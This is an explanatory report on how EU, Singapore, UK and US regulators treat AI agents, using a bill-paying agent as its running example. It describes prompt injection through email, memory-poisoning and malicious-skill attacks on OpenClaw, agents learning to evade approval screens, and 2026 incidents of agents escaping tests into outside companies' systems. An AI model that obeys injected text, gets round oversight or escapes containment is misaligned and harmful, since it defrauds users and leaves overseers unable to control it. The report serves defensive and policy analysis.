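# How governments and regulators treat AI agents as a distinct risk category

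## What an AI agent is and what regulators have to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human involvement. While a chat model only answers questions, an agent can also send an email, book a flight or make a payment. Companies including Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded agents in their browsers and apps since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute.

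Regulators now have to work out whether their rules, most of which they wrote for other kinds of software, fit AI agents. The EU applies its AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in 2024. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically on agents. In the UK, a government institute measures how autonomously AI models can act, while regulators apply existing laws. Two easily confused questions underlie these choices: whether agents bring new risks, and whether the law should treat them as a separate category.

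### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of an agent, starting with three that a simple chat application also has. The central one is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set the model's role and limits. Memory stores earlier conversations or outside documents and supplies them to the model when they are relevant. An agent also has planning and tools. Developers train the model to plan the steps a task needs, and tools connect the agent to other software so that it can search a database, change a file or move money.

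An AI model produces text, which can include a request to use a tool, such as one that accesses a bank account. The software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This continues until the model finishes the task or something stops it. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), treats this loop of planning and acting as what makes a system an agent. By this definition, a chat assistant that looks something up on the web before answering is not yet an agent, because it uses the tool only to retrieve information.

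The law also separates the model from the software around it. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and go into many products. An AI system is the finished product, with its interface, tools and instructions. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) defines an agent in technical terms as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding, which makes it a system that contains a model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law therefore has both a model and a system to regulate, often provided by different companies. The company that trains the model is the model's provider, the company that builds a product on top of it is the system's provider, and a business that uses the agent in its own work is a deployer.

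Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a weakness in this arrangement. The company that trained the model has the most technical expertise, but it cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The companies that know the tools and the setting depend on that company to tell them how the model behaves.

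### An agent that reads email and pays bills

One example will serve from here on. Imagine a personal AI agent, meaning one that a company offers to consumers and that acts for them through their own accounts. It can read its user's email and pay from her bank account, and she has told it to pay her bills as they arrive. ("Sort my bills" is one of the household jobs that the DRCF imagines people handing over.)

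An electricity bill for £84 arrives by email. The scaffolding gives the model the email, the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model requests last month's bill for comparison, and the scaffolding fetches it. The amounts are close, so the model requests a payment of £84 to the account number in the email. The scaffolding sends the order to the bank and returns the bank's confirmation to the model. The model writes the user a short note about the payment, and the loop ends.

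How much an agent like this can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate properties. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue the goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a human has to step in. Either can increase without the other. IMDA illustrates different combinations of the two with an agent for software engineers, and the last column of the table applies the same combinations to the bills agent.

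| Action-space | Autonomy | IMDA's software agent | The bills agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Less | Lists the files in a directory; needs approval to read one | Sees subject lines; needs approval to open an email |
| Smaller | More | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change anything | Reads the whole inbox and works out what the user owes; cannot pay or send |
| Larger | Less | Browses the web and modifies files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Pays and sends email, but the user confirms every payment and message |
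| Larger | More | Browses, writes code, tests it and releases it independently | Pays bills and writes to suppliers on its own judgement |

The distinction is useful because the two properties affect risk differently. IMDA treats the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. Action-space can also expand suddenly. A "computer use" agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, even if no developer has connected it to each service.

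Regulators commonly describe autonomy as a scale. IMDA has four degrees of human involvement, and the UK regulators have five levels of autonomy. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because autonomy is a change of structure, from a model that runs once to one that runs in a loop with tools, rather than a matter of degree. The paper is right about what makes something an agent. But a bill-paying agent that stops for approval before every payment runs the same loop as one that never stops, and the difference between them matters a good deal to the person whose money they spend. Where an agent falls between these two is a design choice, as Stanford HAI notes, and it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes it.

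### What can go wrong

Suppose the user had pasted her electricity bill into a chat model and asked what to do. The model might misread £84 as £840 and advise her to pay that, but she would still have to type the figure into her banking app, and she might well notice the error. If the bills agent, running on the same model, misread the bill in the same way, it would pay £840 without a person checking the amount first. Some of an agent's actions are also hard to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can simply reschedule them, with one that sends email to outsiders.

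An agent can leak data in the same way. If a supplier writes to query an address, the agent might reply with a bank statement attached. The DRCF gives a similar example, in which an agent that manages an inbox inadvertently shares passwords or confidential emails. A chat model that only answers its user can't send data to third parties like this.

A fraudster can try to make an agent pay him without breaking into the user's account. He emails her a message containing a line that instructs any AI reading it to treat the message as an overdue invoice and pay at once. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives both the user's instructions and the email as text, and language models sometimes fail to tell them apart. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, warns that bad actors may use it to induce unauthorised purchases or extract a user's confidential information.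 A chat model can also follow the injected instruction if the user pastes the email in, but it can only give her bad advice.

Requiring approval for each payment would catch only some of this, because people who have to approve a steady stream of requests tire of the alerts and start to trust the agent too readily, a problem IMDA raises. The DRCF adds that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, so the user never experiences these as separate decisions.

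Agents in real trials have failed in comparable ways. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A second trial used improved models and better oversight tools. The system did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were trivial and those models are now about a year old, but a company that tests its bills agent on a few hundred cooperative users should still expect it to do worse with other users.

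If the bills agent pays a fraudster, it is not clear who bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine considers existing rules on unauthorised transactions a partial analogy that does not neatly fit autonomous systems. The difficulty is that the user authorised the agent but not this payment. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, as Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

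### New risks and new law

Regulators differ on whether these risks are new in kind or familiar ones made larger. IMDA calls them familiar because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both. In its view, only the components through which those weaknesses take effect are new. The DRCF allows that some of the risks may be new. IMDA's view fits the bills agent well, because people already pay the wrong amount, send documents to the wrong address and fall for fake invoices.

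The risks that are more likely to be new arise when agents interact with one another. Gardhouse and Oueslati, writing in Tech Policy Press, point to risks that emerge only from these interactions, where no single model's output is harmful by itself. For example, researchers have watched pricing agents in simulated markets settle on high prices without being told to coordinate, though the DRCF notes that these findings come from controlled settings, not real markets.

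Whether the law needs a separate category for agents depends on whether an existing rule relies on something that agents take away, such as a person who makes each decision or a purpose known in advance. It also depends on whether lawmakers could draw a workable line around agents. Knowing whether a risk is new does not settle the question. Payment fraud is an old risk, but it may still call for new law, because a rule that depends on whether the customer authorised the payment gives no clear result when she authorised an agent and the agent made the payment. Existing law can also cover a new technique such as prompt injection, since a firm's duty to keep personal data secure applies whether the data escapes through a careless clerk, a stolen laptop or a malicious email.

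### Three possible answers

A regulator can take the view that existing rules are enough. The best reason is that harm depends far more on what an agent does, and to whom, than on how it works inside. Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share one basic design, yet an agent that ranks job applicants affects people very differently from one that drafts marketing posts, and the law already reflects that difference. The European Commission takes this position on the AI Act, and the UK regulators restated it for personal agents in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

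The regulator can instead keep the existing duties and add guidance written for agents. A firm may accept that it has to keep a human in control but not know which steps of a forty-step task that human should approve. Guidance can specify those steps, and officials can revise it about as fast as the technology changes. For example, IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it again about two weeks later.

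The most demanding option is to write binding rules for agents. Supporters, most forcefully Gardhouse and colleagues, argue that existing frameworks assume static systems whose effects always pass through a human user, and that agents break this assumption. Guidance also cannot force a company to give up a profitable practice, such as steering its users' purchases towards sellers who pay it. Goodman (2026) writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that recommendation algorithms gave platforms control over what people see online, and that agents could extend that control to what people do. The bill she discusses, summarised in *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), would impose a duty of loyalty to the user and set up a US federal registry of trusted agents.

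Nothing stops a government from mixing these, with binding rules for agents that move money, say, and guidance for the rest.

### The trouble with defining "agent"

Binding rules need a definition, but Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that people use the term inconsistently. "Agent" is also an older legal term for a person with authority to act for somebody else, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cautions that the technical term implies neither legal personhood nor legal authority to act.

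The definitions differ in substance. IMDA limits its framework to agents that run on generative AI models, while the DRCF includes recommender systems and other algorithms. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", and generally uses the second term for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. Osmond and Jego reject a similar distinction by the European Data Protection Supervisor, because a single model with tools and a loop already qualifies as agentic. Their position is better for legal purposes, because a law limited to groups of coordinated agents would not cover the bills agent.

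More broadly, Osmond and Jego complain that poor definitions cover too much and too little at once. The summary from the Office of Senator Warner, for example, defines an agent as a system that can perceive its environment, can act autonomously or by preset rules, and makes decisions with minimal human oversight in pursuit of a goal. Read literally, this includes a spam filter. It may also exclude an agent that pays bills if its user taps "confirm" before each payment, because on paper her oversight is more than minimal, even if she stopped reading the requests months ago.

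Other tests also have problems. If the law defines agents by their autonomy, a developer can take a product out of the category by adding a confirmation button, and a user can put it back by switching the button off. A definition based on tools would cover every chat assistant that can search the web. Nannini and colleagues recommend that companies start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the bills agent, that inventory would list payments, an inbox, a bank account and a few suppliers, and a company could draw it up without first deciding whether its product counts as an agent.

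## How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act says that agents "are not a separate category of AI", because two definitions in the Act already cover them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Most agents are AI systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for both systems and models apply.

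Nannini and colleagues regard the absence of a separate category for agents as deliberate. Lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems whatever their design, so that they would not have to rewrite the definition each time the technology changed. The EU therefore does not have to define an agent, and a product does not acquire extra duties simply by becoming one. Extra duties usually depend on the use its maker intends or the capability of its model.

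### Rules for the finished product

Some rules apply to nearly every kind of agent. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The Commission considers both particularly relevant to agents and notes that developers may need to build in safeguards to comply. An agent that pressured an elderly user to hand over her savings could fall under either ban. It is much less clear that either ban would cover an agent that steered each user towards slightly more expensive products because the sellers paid its developer.

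Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. On the help desk, the Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published in July 2026, are more definite. Under these, an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, and the second duty comes from the Commission's interpretation. The Commission has therefore written a rule specifically for agents, although it does not give them their own category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

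Suppose a company offers the email-and-bills agent in the EU. When the agent emails an electricity supplier to query a charge, the email should make clear that an AI wrote it, and for which customer. When it sends a payment order to the bank's computers, it doesn't need to disclose anything, because no person is on the other end. The company can't always know in advance whether a person or a program will open a message, so the Commission wants the agent to identify itself wherever a person is reasonably likely to be involved. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when she authorises a payment. A message is exempt from disclosure only if a person has properly reviewed the text and sent it as her own, so adding an approval button is not enough.

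The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the user of a consumer agent has no duties under it. The company still has its duties as provider, but the agent has no deployer in the legal sense, so no one has to meet the Act's requirements for deployers.

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Their providers have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, or if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, recruitment and the administration of justice. Annex III does not list paying household bills. According to Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, a system that reads invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

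So the high-risk rules would not require the bills agent to meet any particular standard of accuracy or resistance to prompt injection, although a failure of either could empty its user's account. Other EU laws provide some protection. Data protection law covers the personal data in her inbox, and, as Nannini and colleagues point out, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of her messages whenever an agent reads them.

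### The same agent, sorting job applications

Now suppose an employer connects the same agent to its recruitment inbox and asks it to rank the applicants. The model and scaffolding stay the same, and the action-space shrinks because the agent no longer needs a bank account. But the agent is now a high-risk system, because recruitment is in Annex III. Leaving the final choice to a person may not change this. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The agent has that influence if the employer interviews only its top ten applicants.

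These duties will apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

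An agent's "intended purpose" determines who has the provider's duties. The Act bases that purpose on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that markets its agent to recruiters has to meet those duties itself. If it markets the agent only for handling bills and an employer uses it for recruitment, the employer takes on the duties because it has changed the purpose.

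Many agents have no narrow purpose, because their appeal is that they will do whatever the user asks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats such a product as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples show the product screening CVs. A company also cannot avoid this classification by having one agent read the CVs and another score them, because the draft considers the purpose that their linked actions serve together.

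This closes a loophole, but the classification then depends heavily on how the provider markets the agent. An agent sold for "anything in your inbox" could be high-risk even though most of its customers only use it to pay bills, while a rival with identical abilities and carefully worded exclusions would not be.

### Rules for the model underneath

The company that trained the model has its own duties, which are heaviest for models with systemic risk. A model enters this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, or if the Commission designates it. Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII(e) let the Commission consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it, and the Commission's help desk says such factors could be decisive. A model below the computing threshold could therefore come under the stricter rules because it is good at running agents.

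Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how, and includes measures on a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies providers should evaluate, and that its safety measures include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents".

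Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Code gives no guidance on what such measures require when the harm arises only when agents interact, or on whether model providers are responsible for that harm. The objection is fair, because a model provider can test how its own model bargains but cannot control how a rival's agent will respond. Following the Code also gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption that the company complies with the law. By October 2026, however, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

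All of these duties concern large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over a model, so they would do little for a user whose agent misread a bill.

### Dividing the work

*Ahead of the Curve* (June 2025), by the nonprofit The Future Society, was an early attempt to work out what the two sets of rules require in practice. It defines an agent as a model plus scaffolding and assumes that most agents run on models with systemic risk. It concludes that the providers of those models must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that agents create. Werner (2025), in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, wrongly credits the report to the Centre for European Policy Studies.

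Whether the agent itself is high-risk depends on its use. However, The Future Society argued that an agent built on a general-purpose model should count as high-risk by default, unless the provider has deliberately excluded high-risk uses. The Commission's draft guidelines took much the same position a year later.

The report groups the necessary measures under risk assessment, transparency tools, technical deployment controls and human oversight. Staes-Polet, who presented the work in a talk, emphasised that responsibility runs along the whole value chain but weighs most on model providers, because they have the most expertise and resources. Broadly, the model provider builds the basic safeguards, the system provider adapts them to its product, and the deployer applies them in daily use. For the recruitment agent, the division might look like this:

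| Measure | Model provider | System provider | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests how the model behaves once it has tools | Tests the whole agent on sample applications | Checks the results on its own vacancies |
| Transparency tools | Documents the model's known weaknesses | Records every action the agent takes | Reads the records and informs applicants |
| Technical deployment controls | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Confines the agent to the recruitment inbox and builds a way to stop it | Sets permissions and stops the agent when it misbehaves |
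| Human oversight | Explains which outputs people should check | Shows reviewers the evidence behind each ranking | Gives trained staff the time and authority to overrule it |

The system provider depends on information from the model provider, and the employer using the system depends on information from the system provider. If the model provider has never tested the model on long inboxes, for example, the system provider may not know that rankings get worse after the two-hundredth application, and the employer's reviewers will not know to check the later ones more carefully.

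### Where the Act fits agents badly

*Regulating AI Agents*, which Gardhouse and colleagues released in March 2026, mostly builds on the 2025 report. Both came from researchers at The Future Society, and Oueslati co-wrote each. They share the same reading of how the Act covers agents, but the 2026 paper reaches a much harsher conclusion. The 2025 report set out how the Act could govern agents, while warning that the technical standards in preparation would probably not cover all their risks. Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight, and argue that EU policymakers will have to change course soon.

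Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly. Accuracy is a poor fit partly because errors accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it will complete a forty-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time, yet its provider could truthfully report the 99% figure. They think robustness comes closest to what matters, but doubt that developers can yet achieve it.

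Nannini and colleagues set out a twelve-step procedure for complying with the Act as it stands. Their hardest case is an agent whose behaviour changes after release, perhaps because it keeps a memory of past tasks. A recruitment agent, for example, might gradually learn from a manager's choices to favour graduates of two universities. If the provider anticipated and assessed this sort of adaptation, the agent can remain within its original approval. A change beyond that may legally count as a "substantial modification". A provider who cannot trace such changes cannot show whether the agent has been substantially modified, so they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes cannot currently satisfy the Act. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools and memory so that engineers can replay what happened, and automatically monitoring its behaviour for drift.

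This is at least as good evidence that the Act works as that it does not fit agents, because a company arguably should not sell a recruitment tool if it can't tell how the tool's judgements have changed. The Act would fit badly if it also blocked agents that their providers could show were safe.

Misuse receives relatively little attention in the Act itself, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, though the Code of Practice requires extensive precautions from model providers. Those precautions cannot cover every tool that another company later attaches, so Nannini and colleagues want system providers to limit an agent's permissions outside the model. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious email might cause the model to ignore an instruction never to pay a new supplier without asking. The payment would still fail if the scaffolding rejected every payment to an unapproved account. For high-risk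 agents, Nannini and colleagues derive this kind of control from the Act's cybersecurity requirement. That requirement does not cover the bills agent, where the control is most needed.

The privacy objection is that an agent can carry information from one setting into another. An agent that handles a user's whole life might draw on a hospital letter in her inbox when it writes to her insurer or employer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not adequately address this, even if each piece of data was in the inbox legitimately. Data protection law also applies to such an agent, so their argument is stronger against the AI Act than against EU law as a whole.

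Their equity objection is that the Act does not adequately address whether agents make fair decisions or whether people will have equal access to the benefits of agents. The high-risk rules do cover some of the fairness concern in recruitment, where Nannini and colleagues call managing bias critical. Unequal access may become a serious problem, for instance if wealthier consumers can afford agents that negotiate better prices, but a law modelled on product safety is an odd place to solve it.

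The two papers agree most closely on oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues add that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching its goal, may learn to evade oversight. An approval screen is then a weak safeguard, because the agent may find a way to reach its goal without triggering the screen. Restricting what the agent can do is more reliable, but this again makes it less useful.

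### Who enforces the rules

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain the way the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that national authorities do most of the enforcing of the disclosure rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office is responsible only if the same company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. So if OpenAI sold the bills agent, the AI Office would supervise it. But if a start-up sold an identical agent built on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model, and neither could easily investigate a failure alone.

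Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments can afford the technical expertise that agents require. Days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to AI models, the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has since sent requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but should have more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

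A series of accidents in 2026 tested those powers. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model, during a cybersecurity test, had got into the real systems of three companies by searching the web and guessing login details. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. Asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. But OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required on an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

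The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but its powers over an unreleased model are less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, with duties triggered by events such as placing a product on the market. The Act also excludes research and testing before release, but the European Commission explains in its July guidelines that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and into a company's servers does not fit neatly into either category of testing, because the developer intended the test to be closed but the agent reached real systems.

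Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that recalls are also limited because a provider can reply that it has already switched the model off and moved to a new one. He wants regulators to specify preventive measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. A legal category for agents would not by itself resolve the uncertainty in these cases. If its duties also began when a company put the agent on the market, it would still be unclear whether they covered an agent that escaped during testing.

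## Singapore's framework for agents and comparable rules in other countries

Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents, but it carries no penalties. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

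The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the companies that provide models and systems, while Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. These organisations usually decide which tools an agent can use and which of its actions need approval, so the framework's advice can be quite specific.

### Familiar risks, new sources

IMDA considers the risks of agents familiar, but it treats agents' new components as new sources of those risks. For example, when a chat model hallucinates, or makes things up, it writes something false. An agent that hallucinates can also make a plan that can't achieve the task, call a tool that doesn't exist, or give the right tool the wrong figure. Agents also rely on protocols, which are standard ways of communicating with tools and other agents. A company that uses a protocol to connect its agent to an untrusted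 server may let in code that steals its users' data.

The framework lists five types of harm:

- **Erroneous actions:** an agent books a medical appointment for the wrong date.
- **Unauthorised actions:** an agent goes ahead without the approval that company policy requires.
- **Biased or unfair actions:** an agent favours some suppliers over others when it handles procurement.
- **Data breaches:** an agent reveals customer details because it fails to recognise them as sensitive.
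- **Disruption to connected systems:** an agent deletes a company's live code or floods another system with requests.

One failure can belong to several of these categories. If a fraudster's email gets the bills agent to pay him and send him a bank statement, the payment is unauthorised and sending the statement is a data breach.

Version 1.5 added risks from agents' speed and from agents working together. An agent may act faster than anyone can intervene, and an early mistake can spread through later steps. For example, an agent that invents an inventory figure could cause a whole supply chain to order far too much. Agents that share a task may interpret the user's request differently or pursue conflicting goals, as when a customer service agent offers refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks. Companies may also lose track of how many agents they run, which IMDA calls agent sprawl.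 Testing each agent alone would miss many of these problems, and testing them together is harder when some belong to another company.

According to IMDA, researchers are still studying how far systems of several agents create qualitatively different risks, which significantly qualifies the view that agents pose familiar risks.

### Limits on tools and permissions

The framework has four "dimensions": upfront limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, and user responsibility. A company should first ask whether a task needs an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. If the task does need an agent, the company should consider what would make a failure more serious or more likely. The table applies the main factors to the bills agent, with controls adapted from the framework.

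| Risk factor | The bills agent | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Low, because a wrong payment costs the user money | A cap on each payment and on the monthly total |
| Access to sensitive data | Reads a whole inbox and may remember what it finds | Access only to messages from known suppliers; no lasting memory of bank details |
| Scope and reversibility of actions | Sends money and email, both hard to take back | The user's approval for unusual payments and for any attachment |
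| Exposure to outsiders | Anyone can send it an email | A list of approved accounts, enforced by the payment tool |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own steps | A fixed procedure: find the bill, compare it with the last one, check the account, pay |
| Complexity of the task | Low for a routine bill, higher for a disputed charge | Disputed charges go to the user |
| Outside provider | The user cannot see how the agent works | Readable records and a human contact at the company |

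Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions to the model. A company could also split the bills agent in two, so that one agent reads the inbox without access to the bank and the other makes payments without seeing any emails. The framework recommends that agents exchange information in a fixed format, so the reading agent might send only a supplier's name, an amount and a due date. The format would then have no field for an instruction hidden in an email. A fake invoice could still get through because a false amount fits the format, so the payment tool would still need its list of approved accounts.

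Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses strict limits of this kind for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a cryptographic authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside secure hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes, so a malicious message can't extract bank details from it. The hardware blocks any request outside the authorisation and records the attempt.

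Under the framework, companies should also give every agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. An agent acting for someone should never have wider permissions than that person. If the bills agent had its own identity, the bank could tell its payments from those its user made herself, which would help settle a dispute about who authorised what. But IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are poorly suited to this. They are usually designed for one individual with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people or create further agents to do part of its work.

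### Approval, testing and training

IMDA says companies should require human approval at significant points, especially for high-stakes actions or irreversible ones such as payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a check, and users may set their own thresholds, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For the bills agent, "Pay £840 to a new account? Last month's bill was £84" would be much more useful than a page of logs.

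Automation bias, or trusting the agent too readily, can make these approvals worthless. Version 1.5 therefore suggests that companies monitor how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, a company would need to check a sample of the approved actions itself.

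Before releasing an agent, a company should test whether it completes the task, follows company policy and uses the right tools in the right order. It should repeat these tests, because the same agent may behave differently on the same input. IMDA, two other Singapore agencies and Google learned some of this from trials of computer use agents. In one trial, an agent helped people apply for social assistance, and testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. In another trial, testers built a malicious chatbot that told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances it did. Testing only whether the agent finished its task could have missed both failures.

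Since testing can't anticipate everything, the framework advises companies to release agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025. It confined the agents to lower-risk systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. It is now extending access to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. The framework also advises companies to review an agent again after changes such as a new model or tool, because a small modification can have large effects in a complex system.

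The last dimension concerns users, who should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job if the agent fails. This approach suits a company's staff better than it suits consumers. For example, the framework suggests asking users to double-check all the information an agent provides, but a consumer who double-checked every bill would gain little from having an agent pay the bills.

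### OpenClaw as a test case

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project, came out in November 2025 and spread quickly. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework to OpenClaw and draws on the experience of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

OpenClaw has very few limits by default. It inherits the privileges of whoever installs it, so it can open any file that person can, including stored login credentials. If it is connected to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 10 of them critical. Users can also add "skills" (instruction files for particular tasks) from a public marketplace. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills there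 on 1 February and 824 by 16 February.

An agent's long-term memory exposes it to slower attacks. IMDA describes an attacker who plants one instruction to collect all relevant data when preparing financial reports, and another to export any collected data to an outside backup. Each instruction seems reasonable alone, but when the agent later writes a financial report, it follows both and sends the data out. Restarting the agent does not help, because the instructions remain in its memory.

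The study recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud service, with several narrow agents instead of one that can do everything. It also recommends keeping safeguards such as the off switch where the agent can't change them, and having a separate service hold the passwords and insert them only when a request needs one. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) turned this advice into checklists for individuals and organisations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The advisory tells organisations to rebuild the agent from a clean copy after an attack and to include its memory in the recovery.

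IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. Many people will probably ignore this advice and let it read their email and pay their bills, since OpenClaw became popular because it was easy to set up and had access to everything. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and asks only that they choose deliberately instead of leaving the default settings unchanged.

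### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", according to the framework's executive summary. Companies therefore have to decide which actions a person will check. The framework's most detailed example is Dayos, which automated its own IT support with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

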